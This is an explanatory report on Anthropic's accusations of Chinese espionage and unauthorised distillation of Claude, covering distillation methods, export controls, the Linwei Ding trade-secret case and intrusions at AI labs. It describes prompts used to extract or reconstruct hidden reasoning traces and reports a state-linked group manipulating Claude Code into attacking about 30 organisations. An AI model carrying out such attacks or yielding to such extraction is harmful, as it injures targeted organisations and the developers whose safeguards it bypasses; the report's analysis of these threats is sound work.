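# Anthropic's warnings about Chinese espionage and distillation of American AI models

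## What can be taken from an AI company, and what is distillation?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat website, and businesses build it into their own software. Claude is among the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Since 2025 Anthropic has claimed that Chinese spies are after the research secrets of American AI labs, and that Chinese developers train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) set out the second claim and named the developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse.

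Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Until September 2025, companies there could still reach it through subsidiaries registered in other countries. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an excluded region, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, does not serve China either. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people there reach both products with VPN software, which disguises a user's location. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in quantity usually needs something more reliable, such as a proxy service, which resells access to a model by passing customers' requests through its own accounts.

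### Weights, algorithmic secrets and outputs

A rival company or a foreign government could take three quite different things from a business like Anthropic.

The most complete loss would be the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, train it further for other purposes, and try to remove its safeguards, the training and filters that stop it from helping with serious harm. Weights are stored in files on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so taking them requires a break-in or an insider. The files are often hundreds of gigabytes, so a security team can watch for an unusual amount of data leaving the network.

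Algorithmic secrets are unpublished research findings that make training cheaper or models better. Examples include the mixture of data that worked best, a trick that keeps a long training run stable, or the knowledge that a promising idea fails at scale. A finding may be short enough to explain in a conversation or write in a few lines of code, and an engineer can take it to a new employer without copying any files. Whoever takes the secret still needs chips, data and staff to train a model, but saves the cost of the experiments that led to the finding. The company that lost the secret may never find out.

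Outputs are the answers a model gives its users. Anthropic sells these, so a rival needs only an account, in its own name or someone else's, to get them. The rival can then train its own model on the answers, though it receives no weights and learns little directly about how Anthropic built Claude.

The espionage claim is mostly about algorithmic secrets and weights, while the distillation claim is about outputs, so the evidence differs. Every request to Claude passes through systems that Anthropic runs or can monitor, so the company has records of accounts, payments and timing, though outsiders cannot easily inspect them. A leaked research finding may leave no record. The public case for espionage therefore has to rely on prosecutions, what intelligence officials are willing to disclose, and inference from motive.

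### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier work by the computer scientist Rich Caruana. The most accurate systems of the time were very large models, or groups of models whose predictions engineers averaged, and both cost too much to run for millions of users. The researchers wanted a small model that behaved like these larger systems.

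Their insight was that a trained model's wrong answers carry information. Show an image classifier a photograph of a BMW and it will put nearly all its probability on the right label. It will also give a garbage truck a tiny probability, and a carrot a far tinier one, and the gap between those two reflects something the model has learned about what resembles what. The model produces these probabilities from a raw score $z_i$ for each label:

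$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores are 12 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot (these numbers are invented). At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.97%, 0.03% and 0.0006%, and the last two have almost no influence on a student that trains to match them. At $T=5$ they become roughly 77%, 16% and 7%, so all three influence the student's training. The student trains at the high temperature and is then used at $T=1$.

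Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one number that controlled how readily the student guessed "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

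AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic itself points out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation the same day Anthropic made its accusations. The brief counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Developers can then use the teacher's probabilities, or even its internal activations, much as the Google team did.

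A language model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every next word or fragment of a word) and then picks one. A developer that distils a rival's model usually cannot see these probabilities, because it works through the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and the API returns only the chosen words. If the teacher wrote "because" where "since" was almost as likely, the student's training data contains only "because". The developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times, but it has to pay for every repeat. Training on a model's probabilities and training on its text are both called distillation, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Chinese developers is about building a training set from text written by another company's model.

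Researchers have done that openly for years. In 2023 a Stanford team trained a small model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, and others soon followed. However, the terms of service of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In this report, unauthorised distillation means distilling a rival's model against its terms. Whether it also breaks any law is contested. Anthropic calls it "illicit distillation" and refers to "distillation attacks".

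### From prompts to a trained student

To distil a model, a developer first chooses the prompts, which largely decide what the student will get better at. The developer sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the reply, then filters the results by checking the maths answers, running the code, and throwing out refusals and duplicates. Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. Jiang (2026) did this in *DistillGuard*, a test of possible defences, using two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a teacher with about 14 billion weights and a student with about 7 billion. The 10,000 prompts were made up of 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang skipped the filtering to model the simplest possible attacker.

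A Reuters investigation from November 2026, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes examples of distillation in Chinese research papers. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a large Alibaba model further. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller models on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Because the researchers published their work and named the American models they used, the papers are good evidence that distillation is in ordinary use in China, but weak evidence about what any company does covertly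 for its flagship models.

Developers mostly use distilled data after a model's basic training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After that stage, the model encodes a lot of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks. Developers can fix this in two main ways, and a strong teacher model helps with both.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the student a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the student's weights to make each successive word of that answer more probable. Over thousands of examples, the student comes to answer more like the teacher. Jiang's experiment used this method.

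In reinforcement learning, the student model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the student doesn't need an example answer to copy. A simple script can score answers to a maths problem with a known result, or a program that comes with tests. A script can't judge an essay, a legal analysis or a research plan in this way, but a developer can send the attempts to a stronger model with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and use the scores it returns. Anthropic reports seeing grading requests of this type in the traffic it traced to DeepSeek. A developer can also have the stronger model write the tasks, which reinforcement learning needs in large numbers.

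Anthropic counts distillation in exchanges, each made up of one request to the model and its reply. A grading exchange may return a few words and a coding exchange several pages, so two campaigns with the same number of exchanges can yield very different amounts of training material.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes this text, called a reasoning trace, as a prime target for distillers.

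For example, suppose a shop's software has a function that calculates each customer's average order value, and it crashes for some customers. A developer asks the teacher to repair it. The bare answer is one new line of code, which returns zero when a customer has no orders. Training on that request and answer teaches the student one repair. The longer reasoning trace would also explain that the function divides by the number of orders, which is zero for a new customer. The teacher might consider returning an empty value, find that another part of the program sorts customers by this figure and would fail on an empty value, choose zero, and run the function with an empty list to check. Those steps (read the error, find the cause, look at what else depends on the code, test the repair) apply to thousands of other bugs.

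Jiang found that a student model trained on answers with worked steps solved 67.8% of 500 competition maths problems, compared with 31.4% when it was trained on final answers alone. On 164 short programming problems, however, removing the explanations did not lower the score. Jiang's explanation is that the code already contains the reasoning. The shop example is also small enough that a capable student might learn the repair from the code alone. The trace should matter more when a task runs over many files and steps, but Jiang did not test tasks like that. The study also used two related models and kept the teacher's separate reasoning mode off, so the steps it removed were the visible working in ordinary answers. The results support the general point about worked steps, but they don't show how much a frontier model's full trace is worth.

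Companies typically hide that full trace from users, partly for this reason. Distillers then try to get it, or something like it. They can instruct the model to show all its working on hard problems, or submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask for corrections. Anthropic describes prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write down the reasoning behind it. The result is a reconstruction, which may differ from the working that produced the answer but can still be useful training data if the steps are sound.

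### Export controls

Even with good data, the student model's developer needs computing power to train it, and the US has tried to limit China's supply through export controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making tools. The US reasons that training frontier models takes vast numbers of these chips, so developers without them will fall behind. The rules date from October 2022, and *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) explains that the Commerce Department broadened them a year later to close loopholes. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, loosened them by letting officials consider sales to China of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to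 customers in the United States. The department tightened controls again in November 2026. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes new limits on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

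Distillation complicates this policy because a developer short of chips can use the results of computation that an American company has already paid for. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls but also strengthens the case for them, since collecting outputs and training on them at scale takes advanced chips. Both can be true, but how far the need for chips limits the damage to the controls depends on how much computing distillation saves, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for that.

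## What has Anthropic said about Chinese spying on AI labs?

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked what Anthropic had just proposed to the White House for the government's AI plan. Amodei listed three security measures, the last of which was protection against industrial espionage. According to the Council's uncorrected transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that China "is known for large-scale industrial espionage" and that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and said "they may be succeeding".

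Amodei's remark about China's reputation is a general assessment of how the country treats foreign industry, not a claim about AI. He inferred that thieves are after the labs' secrets because the secrets are valuable and easy to carry away, and because China has a history of taking such things. He said only that they "may be succeeding", and named no thief, no lab that had lost anything and no stolen secret. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently but that this was changing. If so, Amodei's inference was weaker when he made it than it is now, because it depends on China having a motive.

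He did not explain the $100 million figure, but other things he told the same audience make it plausible. He said the industry was approaching models that cost billions of dollars to train, and that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance by roughly three quarters each year. As a hypothetical example, a trick that saved a tenth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run would be worth $100 million the first time anyone used it.

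The secrets' short length also drew scepticism. Under Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, a repost of TechCrunch's report on the event, one reader argued that if a secret is only a few lines long, other bright people will work it out without spying. Another replied that some original ideas take only a few lines to express, and that an expert who saw those lines would need nothing else. Both can be right, which makes this kind of espionage harder to prove. When a Chinese lab starts using a technique that an American lab has kept quiet, outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab stole it or came up with it independently.

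Amodei did not attribute DeepSeek's success to theft. The Chinese developer's model had caused alarm in the US two months earlier, but he told Froman that it was one more point on a cost curve the whole industry was following. He credited the company with the same kind of engineering innovation as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and said that it had smuggled some of its chips.

TechCrunch fairly paraphrased Amodei's "I'm sure" when it wrote that companies like Anthropic "are almost certainly being targeted". Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* went further, reporting that Amodei assumed foreign intelligence agencies had already obtained sensitive information. Anthropic declined to comment to TechCrunch on the remarks and pointed to its written proposals to the White House. Those proposals do little to explain the basis for his remarks, because their argument is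 about a different kind of theft.

### The theft of whole models

Four days before the event, Anthropic (2025) had sent those proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In the part on the security of AI labs, the company said that a single AI system could already be worth billions of dollars, which attracts capable thieves of every kind. A frontier model is even more attractive to a country that American export controls cut off from advanced chips, because it is the product of computing power that the country cannot buy. Anthropic concluded that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

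This too is an inference from the value of the target. Anthropic referred to "adversaries" and "certain nations" in this part without naming a country, though it discussed China by name elsewhere in the document. It reported no theft or attempted theft.

Amodei presented his remarks at the Council as a summary of this submission, but he spoke about the theft of algorithmic secrets, which the submission does not mention. Its argument is about model weights, and one of the accompanying proposals is for encryption that protects weights while a model is running. Export controls continue to slow down a rival that steals a secret, but not one that steals a finished model and skips the training. The claim that "they may be succeeding" is also easier to believe about secrets, because a company is less likely to notice their loss.

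Some of Amodei's own remarks suggest that a single theft would not undo the export controls. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he said that running a stolen model is not that difficult, but that using it to develop the next one is substantially harder because its makers have tuned it to their own computing cluster. He also said he worried more about China buying chips than about Chinese companies renting them abroad, because whoever owns enough chips can make model after model. By that reasoning, a stolen model would start to go out of date on the day of the theft, and the thief would still need chips to run it for large numbers of users and to train a successor.

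Amodei also gave Schneider reasons to take a single theft seriously. He thought the US could hope for a lead of two years at most, and that the critical period would fall in 2026 and 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Losing the best model at a bad moment could wipe out much of so short a lead. Anthropic's phrase about the entire regime is still too strong for one theft, but it would fit a thief who could steal every new model.

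Schneider reminded Amodei that he had said, about a year and a half earlier, that a state could steal model weights if it made doing so its top priority. Amodei was now slightly more hopeful. He said keeping the most powerful models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that could defend themselves against hackers. Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic tightens security as its models become more dangerous, in steps called AI Safety Levels. Amodei said the company was then at level 2, which he called strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. Level 3 is meant to stop capable criminals and other non-state groups, and only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states.

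The strongest support Amodei gave in early 2025 for his suspicion that thieves were succeeding was that, by Anthropic's own scale, the company had not yet built its security to keep out a determined government. Chinese spies could therefore have got in, but this doesn't show that they did.

Asked at the Council how Anthropic works with the intelligence agencies, Amodei said the company often talks to them when it worries about a digital attack or an "insider threat", so Anthropic may know of attempts it has not made public. In the submission, Anthropic added that American developers could expose their weights to theft by moving them to authoritarian countries with cheap energy. Amodei told Froman that a host country with divided loyalties could "abscond with a datacenter" and announce that it was now on China's side.

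### Distillation as the theft of trade secrets

When Schneider asked about distillation, Amodei said that he had not looked closely at OpenAI's claim to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its model, and could not tell whether it was accurate. By the end of the year Anthropic was treating the practice as established. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese labs "large and small" were using distillation to "freeload" on American investment, "extracting intellectual property and trade secrets from America's leading companies" to make up for their shortage of computing power (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

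This wording combines the two claims, since "trade secrets" is the natural term for what Amodei said spies were after. But a distiller gets Claude's outputs, which Anthropic sells, not the research behind Claude. Chhabra's description fits hidden reasoning traces better than ordinary answers, at least in the everyday sense of a secret. He also gave only a general assessment, without naming any Chinese lab that had distilled Claude or giving dates or numbers of accounts. Anthropic published those details two months later.

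Chhabra connected Chinese companies to Chinese spies by arguing that China's national security laws let the state compel companies to share data and to cooperate with the military and the intelligence services. He gave this as a reason for Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to cut off Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. If he is right, the state could obtain whatever a Chinese company learned from Claude. But his argument is about the state's legal powers, and he cited no case in which a company had handed anything over.

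He did not claim that anyone had broken into an American AI lab or recruited one of its staff. His one detailed example of Chinese state activity was a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November (covered in Fortune by Smith (2025), *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'*). The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Chhabra said that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes making several requests a second, and that people stepped in only for the main decisions. Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

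In what Anthropic called an espionage campaign, the hackers used its product to spy on other organisations. Anthropic reports what they did as fact, drawn from activity on its own systems, but its attribution of the campaign to the Chinese state is a judgement based on evidence that outsiders have not seen in full. The episode shows that a Chinese state-sponsored group had the skill and access to use Claude at scale. It provides no evidence that the group took or tried to take model weights or research from Anthropic.

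### Leaks and break-ins at Anthropic

Anthropic's public statements became more specific in 2026, but they were about distillation rather than spying. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it had "high confidence" that three Chinese labs had distilled Claude at scale. He was referring to accounts and requests that Anthropic could examine in its own records.

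Anthropic did lose control of some of its secrets that spring, but the known causes were mistakes rather than espionage. According to Fortune (2026), the public first learned of Claude Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, because a security lapse had left details about it in a publicly accessible database. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that around the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error. Claude Code is the software that surrounds the model, so the leak did not include Claude's weights. It did expose proprietary technology and internal plans to anyone, including Chinese developers.

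A more serious incident came in April, when intruders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The company had limited it to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how members of a private Discord channel got in on the day the model was announced. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models and had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the intruders had got beyond the contractor's environment or into its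 own systems.

Nobody connected the group to China. Even so, Lindner, an outside expert who spoke to Fortune, concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". Amodei reasoned similarly in 2025, but Lindner had a better premise, since the incident showed that the barrier was low on at least one day. Lindner's conclusion is still an inference about what a more capable intruder would have done. He was also talking about access to the model, which ends when Anthropic closes the account, not theft of its weights.

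The Romanian newspaper Libertatea's *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and a related model, Fable, on 12 June because officials feared that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere might use them, and that Anthropic responded by blocking access to both models worldwide. The French technology site Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), citing the American outlet Semafor, adds that officials acted partly because they feared that a group linked to Beijing had already gained access to Mythos. If true, that would be the closest thing to a known Chinese intrusion at Anthropic, but it is a second-hand report of what officials feared, and it again concerns use of the model, not possession of it.

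Two days before the restrictions, Anthropic had written to two senators accusing operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of distilling Claude, and gave dates and numbers. The company's next broad disclosure came on 10 September. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that it covered eight months of malicious use of Claude, including a suspected Russian espionage campaign and attempts by Chinese AI firms to extract and replicate the model's capabilities.

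## What evidence is there that AI labs are being spied on?

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer took place at Google. Linwei (Leon) Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files about the data centres where Google trains its AI models while he was setting himself up in business in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but set aside the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

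### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, which gave him access to the kind of material he copied. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of his method, setting out the allegations that prosecutors later took to trial. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged certain transfers of data off its network, and prosecutors said that copying the text into Apple Notes first helped Ding evade immediate detection. He began on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 1,000 files by early May 2023.

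Over the same months, Ding was also working with one Chinese startup and founding another. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software to speed up machine learning, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China starting that October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software that manages large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group that November, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

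Google first detected Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, and only then did it find the earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was abroad. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

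The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, issued the day after the verdict, reports that Ding took more than two thousand pages. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They were engineering documents for the systems that train models, and a company would need a great many chips to use them. They did not include model weights, and they do not much resemble the "few lines of code" that Amodei worried about. Google's investigators used its logs to reconstruct what Ding had uploaded, but someone who memorised a research finding would not have left such a record.

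### Who the theft was for

Theft of trade secrets is a crime in the US whoever gains from it. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected with one. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply to him because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected this argument because the law has no such requirement. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that the Chinese government knew of Ding, but they still failed to prove the required intent or knowledge.

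Their evidence about the Chinese state, which the jury found sufficient, came largely from Ding's own business documents. He had circulated an investor presentation citing Chinese government policies on AI. In December 2023 he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. The programme is one of the state schemes that offer money and other incentives to people who bring expertise to China. A Zhisuan memo from the same month proposed selling services to government agencies and universities.

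Chhabria doubted the economic espionage charges because Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from the last months of 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, the judge told prosecutors it was a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding meant to benefit an arm of the Chinese state when he uploaded the files. In a June order, summarised in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding instead meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

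The August order followed the same reasoning. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

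An acquittal like this one means that no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt. The government could still be right about Ding, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report. It is also unclear whether any Chinese company received the files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the original charge as stealing secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Ding maintained that he never disclosed them, and the jury could convict him of taking them without finding that he had shared them.

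On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The maximum was ten years on each count, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. At the hearing the judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

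Seven weeks later the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It acted under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, and cited the theft, not work for the Chinese state, as its reason. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for capital. Both accounts could be accurate if the affiliate never provided the capital. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets".

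### Attempts to break into OpenAI

Ding was an insider, but two known incidents at OpenAI involved outsiders trying to gain access, which is closer to what most people mean by spying.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file that would have installed malicious software. OpenAI said its defences stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox. This is good evidence of an attempt, because a company can examine the emails it blocks. The evidence on who sent them and why is weaker. OpenAI did not show that the Chinese government directed the group, and the software could have been used to steal research, customer data or something else.

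In the other incident, the hacker succeeded but apparently had nothing to do with China. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Even so, the breach shows that a lone outsider could reach the kind of conversation in which algorithmic secrets come up.

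A group linked to Beijing reportedly accessed Anthropic's Mythos model, which would be a third case, but nobody has published evidence of the access.

### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the US 25 years after the 11 September attacks. The headline of Defense One's report, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), is stronger than the testimony. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush who now runs a security institute at Auburn University, said that an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, would today be "looking at frontier model companies". He was inferring what a competent adversary would do, not describing a known case.

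Two of the other witnesses would have seen secret intelligence in their former jobs. H.R. McMaster was national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and Ben Buchanan advised Joe Biden's White House on AI. Buchanan told the committee that the targets of foreign intelligence now include private companies in particular. McMaster said that for years after 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said many individual states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying. In Defense One's account, none of the four witnesses described a particular operation against an AI lab. Former officials must still protect government secrets, so McMaster and Buchanan may know more than they could say in public.

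David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another think tank, went further at a later hearing of the same committee. Feith opened *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China's army uses "a frontier model stolen from a compromised American AI lab". He told the committee that none of his scenarios was science fiction and that "we have already seen pieces of each one". He gave no example of a stolen model. The only theft from a lab that he named was Ding's, which did not involve a model, and he described the threat of hacking without naming a lab that had been hacked.

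The American government's public accusation, which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made in April 2026, was about distillation through proxy accounts. Axios's account of his memo did not mention break-ins. As of late 2026, no government, court or company has publicly shown that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

### What China has stolen from other industries

There are few public cases of spying at AI labs, so the argument that labs are being spied on relies heavily on what China has done elsewhere. This is reasoning from a base rate, which means using how often something happens in a comparable group as a first estimate before examining the case at hand.

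*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a November 2025 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes decades of Chinese espionage. In 2010 Google announced that China had stolen part of its source code. The attack began when one Google employee clicked a link in a message, and it also hit several dozen other companies. In 2014 the US charged five Chinese military officers with hacking targets that included the nuclear company Westinghouse and the aluminium producer Alcoa. In 2021 it charged people associated with a provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security over a campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018 and reached defence contractors, an airline and a Californian technology company.

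Insiders account for many of the other cases. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get around security controls and took secret formulas for food-packaging coatings that several companies had spent about $120 million developing. Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric employee, took turbine designs. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reports that a senior official called his case "textbook economic espionage". The same article reports that Yanjun Xu, the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the US for trial, was sentenced to 20 years for economic espionage.

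These cases show that Chinese state agencies steal commercial technology, that both hackers and employees have been involved, and that one of the victims is now a leading AI developer. The Chinese government has also declared AI a priority since at least 2017. Together, these facts justify a high initial estimate of the chance that Chinese intelligence has tried to get into American AI labs.

ITIF's history shows a pattern of espionage, but it can't be used to work out what share of attractive targets China goes after or how often it gets in, because it collects known cases and doesn't count the companies that weren't spied on. Investigators are also more likely to take an interest in a company that makes jet engines than in one that makes furniture. AI may differ from older industries because researchers publish much of their work and often change employers, which gives rivals legal ways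 to learn much of what they want. If Lohn's testimony is correct that China until recently had limited reasons to steal AI, older industries are a poor guide to the last few years but a better one to the next few.

Some accusations also fail in court. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, a judge found that prosecutors had not proved that Fujian Jinhua misappropriated data from the American memory-chip maker Micron. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department abandoned its case against the Pangang Group companies mid-trial. That case, over a DuPont process for making white pigment, was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned business under the Economic Espionage Act. Even Zheng's jury convicted him only of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could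 not agree on seven more. Counting charges would overstate the number of proven thefts, but it would also miss undetected ones.

Many of the insider cases look like Ding's, in that the thief stood to profit from an incentive the state had set up. Zheng had a parts business in China. Xiaorong You and her Chinese partners received millions of dollars in government grants for a company that planned to sell the coating. The Chinese government doesn't need to direct people like this if it reliably pays them for what they bring. ITIF presents this as part of an organised system of espionage, but an American criminal court has to decide what one defendant intended when he copied the files. Chhabria's ruling and ITIF's account can therefore both be correct.

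### Why silence is weak evidence

No theft of model weights has become public, but that is reassuring only if thefts usually come to light, and they might not for several reasons.

A lab may not know it is being spied on. Google logged transfers from its network, but Ding still copied its files for a year without being caught. If he had not uploaded more files in December 2023, or had skipped the Beijing conference, he might have left the country before anyone checked his past transfers.

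A company that knows it has been breached may keep quiet. OpenAI's staff knew about the forum breach for more than a year before a newspaper reported it. Companies have reason to avoid alarming customers and investors, and they may not want other attackers to learn what worked.

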